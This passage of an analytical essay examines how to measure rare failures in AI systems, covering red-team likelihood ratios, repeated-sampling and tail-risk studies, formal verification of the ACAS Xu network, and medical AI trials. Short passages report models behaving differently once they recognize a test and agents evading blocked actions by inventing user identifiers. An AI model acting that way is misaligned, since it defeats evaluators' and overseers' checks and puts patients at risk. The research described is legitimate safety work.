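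### Tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones

Adding prompts is an expensive way to raise the likelihood ratio. It is cheaper to find a test that unsafe models usually fail and safe ones usually pass. Kaur gives the example of an expert tester whose campaign draws a harmful reply from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign finds nothing, the ratio in favor of safety is

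(1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.9) = 9.

At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a fixed benchmark needs about 4,400 prompts to match that single campaign. (The campaign counts as one trial even if the tester asks a hundred questions, because each question depends on the replies before it.)

Suppose the campaign draws a harmful reply from 90% of unsafe models and also from 90% of acceptable ones. A clean result is then equally likely from either kind of model, so the ratio is 1 and the result doesn't help tell them apart. If the rates are 90% for unsafe models and 85% for acceptable ones, five clean campaigns are still weaker evidence than one clean campaign by the expert. Readers therefore need both rates to interpret a clean result, not only the rate for unsafe models.

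To learn either figure, testers have to try the test on models whose safety they already know. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build deliberately unsafe reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect them. A hospital could similarly ask the supplier to remove the list of drug interactions from a copy of the chatbot and put the copy through the same test. If the damaged copy also passes, the real chatbot's pass is very little evidence that it is safe.

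*EvalDetectBench* (2026) and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) both warn that models may behave better or worse when they recognize a test. Adding prompts makes an unsafe model less likely to pass by luck, but it doesn't rule out a pass due to test recognition. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of recognizing the test and then behaving perfectly until it ends. It will produce a clean result at least 20% of the time, so the likelihood ratio favoring "safe" over "unsafe" can't exceed 1/0.2 = 5, whether the test has 500 prompts or five million. The zero-failure bound treats each clean reply as independent evidence, but here recognizing the test can make every reply clean.

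### Asking the same question again

Most safety benchmarks give the model each prompt only once or a few times. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models 20 times each, using five random seeds (starting numbers for the random draws) at each of four temperatures. Another model judged whether each reply refused, partly complied or fully complied. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received different verdicts across the 20 runs.

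Setting the temperature to zero reduced this variation, but between 5% and 12% of requests still received different verdicts with different seeds. Larsen thinks the likely cause is rounding in the graphics processors, which can vary from run to run. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73% of requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 18%. The judge was also inconsistent, giving mixed verdicts on nine of the 154 requests to which Qwen gave five identical replies.

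Many of the changes were also fairly harmless, since they were only between refusal and partial compliance. If partial compliance counts as refusal, the average share of requests with changing verdicts falls from 25% to 11%. For Llama, verdicts changed on 89% of requests for copyrighted text and on none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

Larsen recommends running each prompt at least three times, because a single run of Llama matched the majority verdict of all 20 runs only 92.5% of the time. This is sensible advice for finding the typical verdict but poor advice for a hospital, because a question that draws a dangerous reply in one of 20 runs would still have a majority verdict of safe.

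*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) found that Gemma 3N E4B, a small model, failed in about 5.5% of runs even at temperature 0, the least random setting, compared with 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) gives the same three figures for the same model and temperatures. The two papers report one experiment, so the second does not replicate the first. Their larger comparisons also share four models and a sampling schedule, although one paper reports about 90 prompts and the other about 225.

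"Failure" here includes gibberish and any reply to a harmful request that lacks an explicit refusal, even if the reply gives no harmful help. In the larger comparison, Gemma failed by this definition in 19.5% of 9,000 runs at temperature 0, but only 5.4% of the replies were harmful.

Broadwater compares such rates with a benchmark-style score of 0.978 for the same model, taken from three runs per prompt, and concludes that short tests hide failures. On Broadwater's own scale, which deducts half a point for a missing refusal and a whole point for a harmful reply, the 9,000 runs score about 0.88. The number of runs can't explain most of that gap, because three runs and 100 runs per prompt estimate the same average, so something else must have differed between the two measurements. Repeated runs do show which prompts fail only occasionally.

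In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when asked each one once at temperature zero, but it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them over 10,000 random draws per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

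With so many draws, a judge that wrongly flags only one safe reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of the requests, even if the model never failed. But even if all of Olmo's flagged requests were false alarms, the judge's error rate on Olmo's replies would be only about 2 in 100,000, so false alarms probably account for only part of Llama's 74%. Most of the models in these studies are small, and Larsen warns that larger ones may be more or less stable.

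### Estimating failures too rare to count

A hospital cannot have pharmacists mark 10,000 replies to every question. Methods for estimating how often rare failures occur from far fewer replies all use an assumption in place of some of the missing data.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the worst cases in a small test. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that the model gives the unwanted reply, which may be tiny but is often above zero. The worst prompt among 1,000 is usually worse than the worst among 100, and extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, predicts how fast the worst case grows. Jones and colleagues turn each probability p into a score,

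score = −ln(−ln p),

which is higher for riskier prompts. The highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use.

When 900 prompts were used to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the settings tested, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a hospital, where it could be the difference between 100 and 1,000 dangerous replies a year. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because that is quick to compute, so they missed the same content in different wording.

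The forecast assumes that the line stays straight beyond the tested range and that the test prompts come from the same mix as the prompts users send. The second assumption is harder to meet for the medication chatbot. If no test prompt comes from someone who has taken too many tablets, the ten highest scores contain no information about prompts from people who have.

Angell and colleagues take a different approach. They alter the model so that harmful replies become common, sample from the altered version, and correct for the alteration afterwards. Suppose the real chatbot gives a certain bad reply with probability 1 in 10,000 and the altered one gives it with probability 1 in 10. Each time the altered chatbot produces that reply, it counts as one-thousandth of a failure. In general, the estimate from k replies is

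(1/k) × the sum, over the harmful replies, of P_real(reply) / P_altered(reply).

Statisticians call this importance sampling. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the real one can. With 500 replies, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary counting. The method needs access to the model's parameters, which a hospital that rents a model from an outside company does not have.

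Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, also make failures common first. Their method needs two versions of a model, from before and after extra training meant to suppress a failure. The difference between them shows how much the training changed the probability of each next token. Reversing that change, and continuing in the same direction past the earlier version, produces a series of models that fail increasingly often.

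In the main example, the failure is a line of code that checks a password-like secret and whose running time can leak information about it. Two thousand runs of the real model typically produce no failures. One of the amplified models failed in 124 of 1,024 runs, or 12%. The method uses the token probabilities in those 124 failures to estimate how quickly the failure rate changes with each step along the series, then extrapolates to the real model.

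Small errors in the slope compound with each step. If failures become five times rarer with each step, five steps reduce a 12% failure rate to about 1 in 26,000. If they become only four times rarer, the failure rate is about 1 in 8,500, three times as high.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 of their estimates with direct counts, some of which took hundreds of thousands of runs. Thirty-seven were within a factor of three, at rates down to a few in 100,000. Of the others, one was about eight times too low and another five times too high. As a cross-check, they also applied importance sampling to the same amplified runs. It was often accurate, but one estimate was 77 times too low because the amplified sample contained none of the failing programs that the real model wrote. An auditor could not have detected this error without the direct count, which revealed the missing failures.

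These are good results on an easy kind of problem. The tests used one model with eight billion parameters, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. A program could check whether each piece had failed, whereas no program can reliably check whether advice about medicines is safe. Every case also had at least five failures in the direct count, so nobody has checked the method on rarer failures.

### From one prompt to all prompts

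Nazeri and colleagues compute a proven minimum for the probability of a harmful reply. Their program treats the possible replies to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token, and explores the branches that look most likely to turn harmful. When the judge marks a partial reply as harmful, the program adds the probability of reaching that point to its total. It counts unexplored branches as zero, so the total, unlike an estimate, can be too low but never too high.

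For one prompt to the model Phi-4, at temperature 1.0, ordinary sampling showed only that the probability of a harmful reply was between zero and 26%. With the same budget of 1,000 tokens, the tree search raised the lower bound to about 2 in 100 trillion. On a different prompt, the lower bound for Llama 3.2 3B was about 1.3 in a million.

A lower bound on the probability of failure can show that a chatbot is dangerous but not that it is safe. A bound of 2 in 100 trillion proves that the failure is possible, but it doesn't show that the failure is negligible, because the true probability could still be as high as 26%. If the search finds nothing, the bound is zero, which is no evidence of safety either, because the harmful replies may lie on branches the program never explored.

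The method also assumes that once a reply becomes harmful, later text cannot make it safe. This is always true when the judge checks for forbidden words, as it did in most of the experiments. It may fail for medical advice, where a reply can open with "Yes, many people take both" and then explain why this patient should not.

Even knowing the exact probability of a harmful response to one prompt reveals little about the probability for another. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each without changing the meaning, then estimated the probability of harm for every version. Rewording often changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion for the original and 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst rewording. Exhaustive tests of "Can I take ibuprofen with my warfarin?" could therefore miss a serious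 problem with "is advil ok w my blood thinner".

The overall failure rate is an average over all prompts, weighted by how often each one occurs:

overall rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Suppose a hospital proves that its chatbot gives a bad reply at least once in 100 times on a group of prompts that makes up 1% of use. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 10,000, or about 100 bad replies in a year of a million questions, however well it handles everything else. Now suppose the hospital proves instead that the chatbot fails at most once in a million times on that same group. The chatbot could still fail every time in the other 99% of use, so the proven upper limit on its overall failure rate is just over 99%.

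The zero-failure bound covers the whole tool because testers draw the questions from the full operational profile, but it holds only at a stated confidence level. Nazeri and colleagues give bounds for a single prompt and leave extending them to many prompts for future work.

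## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: what a proof covers

The bounds for language models held either at a stated confidence or for one prompt at a time. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, including inputs nobody has tried, and researchers have produced such proofs for some small neural networks. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on when to turn to avoid other aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that an early version of its networks never gives certain kinds of bad advice.

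ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table that matched sensor readings to actions. The table took more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying amount for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. A table has a finite number of entries, but a network also gives an answer for every reading in between, and any of those answers could be wrong. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had failed, the zero-failure bound would still allow a failure rate of two per million encounters.

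Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system chooses the action with the lowest score. It has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Between its inputs and outputs, each network has 300 units that do simple arithmetic.

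### One property in words and as a formula

One of the properties is that if an intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network never advises "clear of conflict". As a formula, it reads:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then score(clear of conflict) > the lowest score among the four turns.

Here ρ is the distance in feet, and θ is the intruder's direction in radians, so 0.06 is about 3.4 degrees to either side. ψ is the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, and is about 3.14 when the two fly head-on. The last two inputs are the two aircraft's speeds in feet per second. Infinitely many situations fit this description, and Katz and colleagues proved the property for all of them in each of the 42 networks they checked. The proofs took about eight hours in total.

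They checked ten properties, four on 36 to 45 networks each and six on one network each, for a total of 171 cases. They proved that the property held in 130 cases, found a violation in 36, and ran out of time in five.

Thirty-five of the 36 violations were of a single property, which required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone. The researchers later judged these violations acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, even when that advice was to turn. The fault was therefore in the specification. The remaining violation was a real discrepancy between a network and the lookup table. It had also appeared in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network.

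The proved formula also covers less than its verbal description might suggest. At the speeds it assumes, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they would meet in under a second. A strong turn changes the drone's heading by 3 degrees per second and, even if it began immediately, would move the drone only about 20 feet off its original line in that time. The proof rules out a wrong "clear of conflict", but it doesn't show that the drone avoids the collision. Katz and colleagues left that question for later work.

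Engineers call a proof about a network's outputs alone "open-loop". A "closed-loop" proof also covers how the aircraft moves in response and what the network then advises. In the report on a 2026 competition for closed-loop proofs, Sasaki calls the competition complementary to the one for networks alone.

### Checking every case in a toy network

Each unit in these networks adds up its inputs, multiplied by fixed weights, and passes on the total if it is positive. If the total is negative, the unit outputs zero. Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

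ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Without this switch to zero, the whole network would reduce to one linear formula, which is easy to check. Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a toy network with one input, x, and two ReLU units, A and B:

A = max(0, x)

B = max(0, −x)

output = A + B

Suppose the requirement is that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. The program searches for a violation, meaning an x in that range that gives an output above 1. Each of the two units is either on (passing its total through) or off (outputting zero), so there are four cases.

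| Unit A | Unit B | Possible values of x | Output | Can it exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0 | 0 | No |
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | x | No |
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | −x | No |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 | No |

Once the program has assumed which units are on, the remaining problem is linear, so standard algorithms can determine exactly whether a violation exists. None of the four cases contains one, so the requirement holds for every x in the range. If the requirement had been an output of at most 0.8, the second case would have contained a violation such as x = 0.9, which anyone could confirm by running the network.

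A third unit would double the number of cases to eight, and a fourth would double it again to 16. With 300 units there are 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case.

### How bounds remove most of the cases

A program can skip most cases by working out the range of values each unit can take. In the toy network, x lies between −1 and 1, so A and B each lie between 0 and 1, and the output lies between 0 and 2. This range is too loose to prove that the output stays below 1, because the calculation leaves out that A and B are never both positive.

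The program therefore splits the problem on unit A alone. If A is on, x is between 0 and 1, so B must output zero and the total is at most 1. If A is off, x is between −1 and 0, and the total is again at most 1. The program needs only two cases instead of four because fixing A also fixes B. This combination of splitting and bounding is called branch and bound. If the requirement had covered only x from 0.2 to 1, the bounds would have fixed both units from the start, and the program would not have needed to split.

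The same thing happens in the larger ACAS Xu networks, where splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough for the bounds to fix all the others. Reluplex also delays splitting. It starts with trial values that may break the ReLU rule at some units, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. The head-on property took about 1,240 splits per network. Other properties were much harder, and one took four and a half days of computing to prove for 41 networks.

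### What the tools could handle by 2025

Researchers compare their tools at an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools. The ACAS Xu test contained the original 171 questions and 15 more, and allowed 116 seconds for each. Three tools answered all 186, including the five that Reluplex had failed to answer. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

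The table shows how many questions the winning tool settled, either with a proof or by finding a violation, on ACAS Xu and four other kinds of network.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Collision-avoidance rules | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same label for reworded sentences | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after tiny changes to an image | 125 of 200 |
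| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after tiny changes to an image | 129 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but each question about it covers only one photograph and slight changes to it, in some cases to a single pixel. A question about head-on encounters covers a much larger share of ACAS Xu's possible inputs.

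The vision transformers are the most relevant to LLMs because they share the same basic design. They are far smaller than VGG-16 but harder to check, since their arithmetic doesn't split neatly into on and off cases. The result of 125 out of 200 somewhat understates what the tools can do, because the organizers had removed the questions that were easiest to prove. But these transformers are also simplified, with two or three layers.

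Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small language models in the repeated-sampling tests, has about 100,000 times as many parameters as these transformers. A 200-token reply takes 200 runs of the model, and a proof about a single run would cover only the probabilities for one token.

The two sentence classifiers come closest to the hospital's medication chatbot, and one of them sorts queries from a medical dataset. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which define a point in 30-dimensional space. For each sentence, the benchmark takes the smallest box that contains the points for several rewordings and tests whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. It did so for 433 boxes and failed for 647.

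A successful proof covers every point in the box, but it is hard to say which sentences those points represent. A patient's own wording might land outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. A failure might also occur only at points that no real sentence produces. Nobody has proved anything about the language model that turns sentences into points.

The tools make mistakes. On 50 problems that the organizers knew had violations, one tool wrongly reported 18 properties as proved and another wrongly reported 12. Rounding also causes errors, and some violations appeared on one computer but not on another. Reluplex rounds its arithmetic for speed, so even its results fall slightly short of a strict guarantee. One remedy is for each tool to write out its proof for a simpler program to check, which Kaulen and colleagues describe as a long-term goal for the competition.

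### No formula for safe medical advice

Better tools may well overcome the problem of network size. In eight years, the computing time for the ACAS Xu questions dropped from days to less than two minutes each. The specification is a different kind of obstacle, because even a faster tool can only prove a formula it is given.

The head-on property specifies a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs, both as inequalities between physical quantities. A similar property for the chatbot might be that whenever a patient asks about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, the reply advises against it. The input range would have to include every way of asking this, such as "is advil ok w my blood thinner", and exclude everything else. The condition on the outputs would have to cover every reply that a careful pharmacist would accept. Nobody has written a formula for either part, let alone for the broader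 property "gives safe medical advice".

A hospital could train one classifier to recognize such questions and another to recognize safe replies, and use them in place of the missing formulas. But any proof would then show only that the chatbot satisfies the classifiers. If the second classifier labels a reply that omits the bleeding risk as safe, the chatbot could give that reply and the proof would still hold.

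A specification can be wrong even for a simple system. Katz and colleagues describe their toy network as always returning its input, but by their equations it returns the absolute value, so an input of −1 gives 1. Their example uses only inputs from 0 to 1, where the two descriptions agree, so the method could not have revealed the error.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, give an example from ordinary programming. A program receives a list of numbers and must sort every third one, starting with the first, and leave the rest alone. The specification needs three conditions:

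- the output contains the same numbers as the input;
- the numbers in the other positions have not moved;
- every third number is in increasing order (or equal to the one before).

If the author forgets the first condition, a program that replaces every third number with zero meets the specification, because the other numbers haven't moved and a row of zeros counts as sorted. A proof that this program is correct would be valid even though the program is useless.

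Yang and colleagues asked six LLMs to write specifications for 164 small programming problems like this one. A specification passed if an LLM could prove that the specification accepted all the correct outputs in a test set and could not prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28% of the problems, and the worst passed on 1%.

These scores probably understate how well the models write specifications. When Yang and colleagues put specifications written by human experts through the first part of the test, the best LLM could complete the proofs for only 30% of them, so many of the failures come from the difficulty of the proofs. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, it was hard to tell a good specification from a bad one, even for short programs with clear descriptions and hundreds of known correct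 answers.

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe behavior in LLM agents (LLMs that take actions such as looking up records or sending orders). They also regard specification as the bottleneck. In one benchmark, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was valid 96% of the time but had the right meaning only 25% of the time. The best model with extra training for the task got the meaning right 34% of the time. A checker that works from a mistranslated requirement can approve an unsafe plan.

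### Whether AI-written proofs change this

AI can now write long proofs that a computer checks line by line. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, worked mainly on proving software correct for twelve years, then switched to random testing, largely because proofs took so much work. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, wrote about 165,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Updating the proofs for one feature they added later took about one person-year.

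In Donaldson's experience, AI models improved greatly in late 2025. With their help, he quickly produced a sizeable proof in Lean, a proof-checking language he had never used. The models' mistakes matter little here because the checker rejects any proof with an error, so a bad attempt only wastes time.

The checker offers no such protection against a wrong specification, because it checks only that the proof establishes the stated theorem, not that the theorem is what the hospital needed. Donaldson therefore thinks reviewing and testing specifications matters more now that AI writes the proofs. If an AI model also writes the specification, a person still has to check that it captures the right requirements.

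Donaldson is also less sure that AI will remove the limits on fully automatic checking, since a clever model doesn't reduce the number of cases. AI has become good at finding proofs, although that is also intractable in general, but he argues that writing a proof is more like programming than like searching through cases. That seems right for a kernel, because its programmers had reasons for each line and a proof can spell them out. Training provides no such reasons for an LLM's parameters, so it is unclear what a short proof about the LLM's advice would look like.

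Proofs are more promising for the ordinary software around the model. Donaldson and his collaborators have begun Keystone, a project to prove the correctness of software that runs LLMs for many users at once. This software has a precise specification, because a model's parameters and the text so far determine the next-token calculation exactly. The hard part is showing that a heavily optimized program performs that calculation faithfully.

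Such a proof would be useful to a hospital, because faults in this software could crash the service or let one user's data affect another's session. But if the model itself gives a high probability to "Yes, you can take both", correct software will reproduce that probability exactly.

A hospital could also prove things about the short program described earlier, which blocks any reply with a dose above the label's maximum. If the program looks for numbers of milligrams, a proof could show that it never lets through a number above the maximum. But the reply "take four tablets every hour" would pass, because it doesn't mention milligrams. The hospital could close that gap by making the chatbot fill in separate fields for the drug, dose and frequency, and having the program write the sentence from them. This approach suits fixed dosing rules, like those of the insulin assistant in a later section,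 but open-ended advice doesn't fit into fields so easily.

For agents, the equivalent is a rule about actions, such as "never open a patient's record before confirming the patient's identity". Actions are easier to specify than advice because the software records each one as a distinct event. Dantas and colleagues' Agent-C system checks rules about the order of actions while the model writes its next step. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 84% to 100% and the share of tasks completed from 66% to 71%, because it steers the model to a permitted action when the model would otherwise break a rule.

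Simply blocking forbidden actions worked much less well in another study in the review. Its controls stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions by customer-service agents, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. When the controls blocked one route, the agents often found another unsafe one, and some invented user identifiers to get past identity checks. An invented identifier could also satisfy the patient-record rule if the rule required only that the agent had submitted an identifier, without requiring that it belonged to the person asking.

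The evidence on these systems is still limited. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the nine main claims in their review the lowest of four certainty ratings, because most rest on one or two studies in narrow settings. The result about blocked actions comes from a single study.

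## Retinal screening, mammography and a sepsis alert: trials and outside validation

Some medical AI systems return a yes, a no or a number, which researchers can check against expert graders' findings or later tests without having to define good advice in a formula. IDx-DR looks for eye disease in people with diabetes, Transpara helps radiologists read mammograms, and the Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Investigators tested IDx-DR and Transpara in trials planned in advance. The sepsis model was already in use at hundreds of US hospitals when outside researchers reported that it missed two-thirds of cases.

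### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

IDx-DR reports whether a patient has "more than mild" diabetic eye disease. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) compared its results with those of expert graders for 819 people.

| | Graders found disease | Graders found no disease |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR reported disease | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR reported no disease | 25 | 556 |
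| Total | 198 | 621 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 173 of 198, or 87.4%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 556 of 621, or 89.5%.

A patient who has just tested positive wants to know the chance that the result is right, called the positive predictive value. In the trial it was 173/238, or 73%, but it depends on how common the disease is. If only 5% of a clinic's patients had the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 44 true positives and 99 false positives per 1,000 patients, so only about three in ten positive results would be right.

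Many systems give each patient a score, and the hospital chooses a threshold above which the score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. To compare systems without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 4, and three without it score 5, 3 and 1. In five of the six possible pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, the patient with sepsis has the higher score, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. The AUC doesn't show how many false alarms a hospital will get, because that depends on the threshold and on how common the disease is.

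### IDx-DR: a trial with the answers locked away

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Doctors can treat it if they find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get eye exams as often as recommended. IDx-DR is an AI system that tests for it in the family doctor's office. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and the system decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist, without a doctor looking at the images.

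In 2017, Abràmoff and his co-authors enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten US primary care practices. The staff who ran the system had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training, about what one would expect in an ordinary clinic.

The correct answers came from three graders at a specialist reading center in Wisconsin, who voted on how severe the disease was without knowing what IDx-DR had reported. They worked from wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, which certified photographers took with a different camera. IDx, which makes the system, paid for the trial, so an outside firm locked the software before the first patient arrived and kept the results from the company until the data were final.

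The investigators had also agreed with the FDA that the trial had to show, with high confidence, that the system's sensitivity was above 75% and its specificity above 77.5%. They were aiming for 85% and 82.5%. Partway through, they recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases, as the plan allowed, and adjusted the specificity for this. The final estimates were 87.2% for sensitivity (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and 90.7% for specificity (88.3% to 92.7%). The system passed easily, although its true sensitivity could still be a few points below the 85% goal.

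Missing results are a common weakness in such trials. In this one, the software rejected 33 people's photographs as too poor to read, and ten of those people had the disease. Counting those ten as missed cases lowers the sensitivity to 83%, though a rejected photograph is less dangerous than a false negative because the clinic knows the test failed. Another 40 people lacked a complete grading from Wisconsin. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above 75%.

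Most of the missed cases were mild enough to wait. Based on the photographs, 38 people had sight-threatening disease, and the system flagged 37 of them. Retinal scans, which detect swelling that photographs can miss, raised the number to 51, and the system flagged 47 of them.

An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. In the clinics, the share of cases missed was about four times as high. Abràmoff and colleagues give three likely reasons. First, the laboratory graders used only the images given to the software, whereas the Wisconsin graders had better ones and could find disease that was not visible in the software's images. Second, beginners took the clinic photographs. Third, the clinic patients were less selected. Any of these differences could also affect a benchmark for another medical system without being visible in the score.

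In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, the same population as in the trial. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to diagnose without a clinician also interpreting the images. The authorization covers only diabetic eye disease. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them received a "no disease" result. That result was correct for diabetic eye disease, but a patient could easily take it to mean that their eyes are healthy.

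IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore, and its manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The manufacturer also accepts legal liability for the system's results by contract, which is unusual. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a review, cites a Dutch study in which sensitivity ranged from 79% to 91% and specificity from 85% to 94%, depending on the grading standard used.

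*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomized trial called ACCESS, in which offering an autonomous AI examination raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye screening to 100%. That is probably a bigger gain than a few points of sensitivity would bring, since a patient who skips the examination cannot be diagnosed. It does not show that fewer people go blind, because that also depends on whether patients who test positive get treatment.

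### MASAI: what happened to the women afterwards

The IDx-DR trial measured whether the software agreed with experts. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) went further and compared outcomes for two groups of women, only one of which had AI-supported screening.

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, the Transpara software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read most of them, two read those with the highest scores, and the software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check. The trial tested radiologists working with the software, so its results don't show how well the software would do alone.

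Between April 2021 and December 2022, investigators at four sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. Because the groups were large and the women were assigned at random, both groups very likely started with about the same number of cancers. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

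| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, an increase of 29%, with 44% fewer readings. It also recalled 83 more women, but the extra cancers account for 76 of those recalls, so the number of false alarms was nearly the same (772 with AI and 765 without).

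### Why the cancers between screenings matter more

Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms, and a woman whose screening finds one goes through treatment without benefiting from it. A system could raise its detection rate by finding more of these cancers, and this would not be apparent from the number of cancers found at screening.

Interval cancers are more informative. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years if no further screening is due. They tend to be more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds. If AI support catches dangerous cancers that radiologists would otherwise miss, there should be fewer interval cancers.

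Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported that after two years of follow-up the interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93 women, under a headline about "fewer missed cancer cases".

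The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third in interval cancers to an increase of 18%. The investigators had designed the trial to test only whether AI support was at least not much worse. They had set the limit in advance at 20% more interval cancers, and the upper end of the interval fell just below it. This is still a valuable finding because the radiologists did little more than half the usual reading, and a Swedish region short of radiologists could reasonably act on it.

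Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant difference, while specificity stayed at 98.5%. For a screening program, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

This formula includes the extra cancers found at screening, even any that were harmless. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from the higher detection rate, so the doubt about the detection rate also applies to that improvement.

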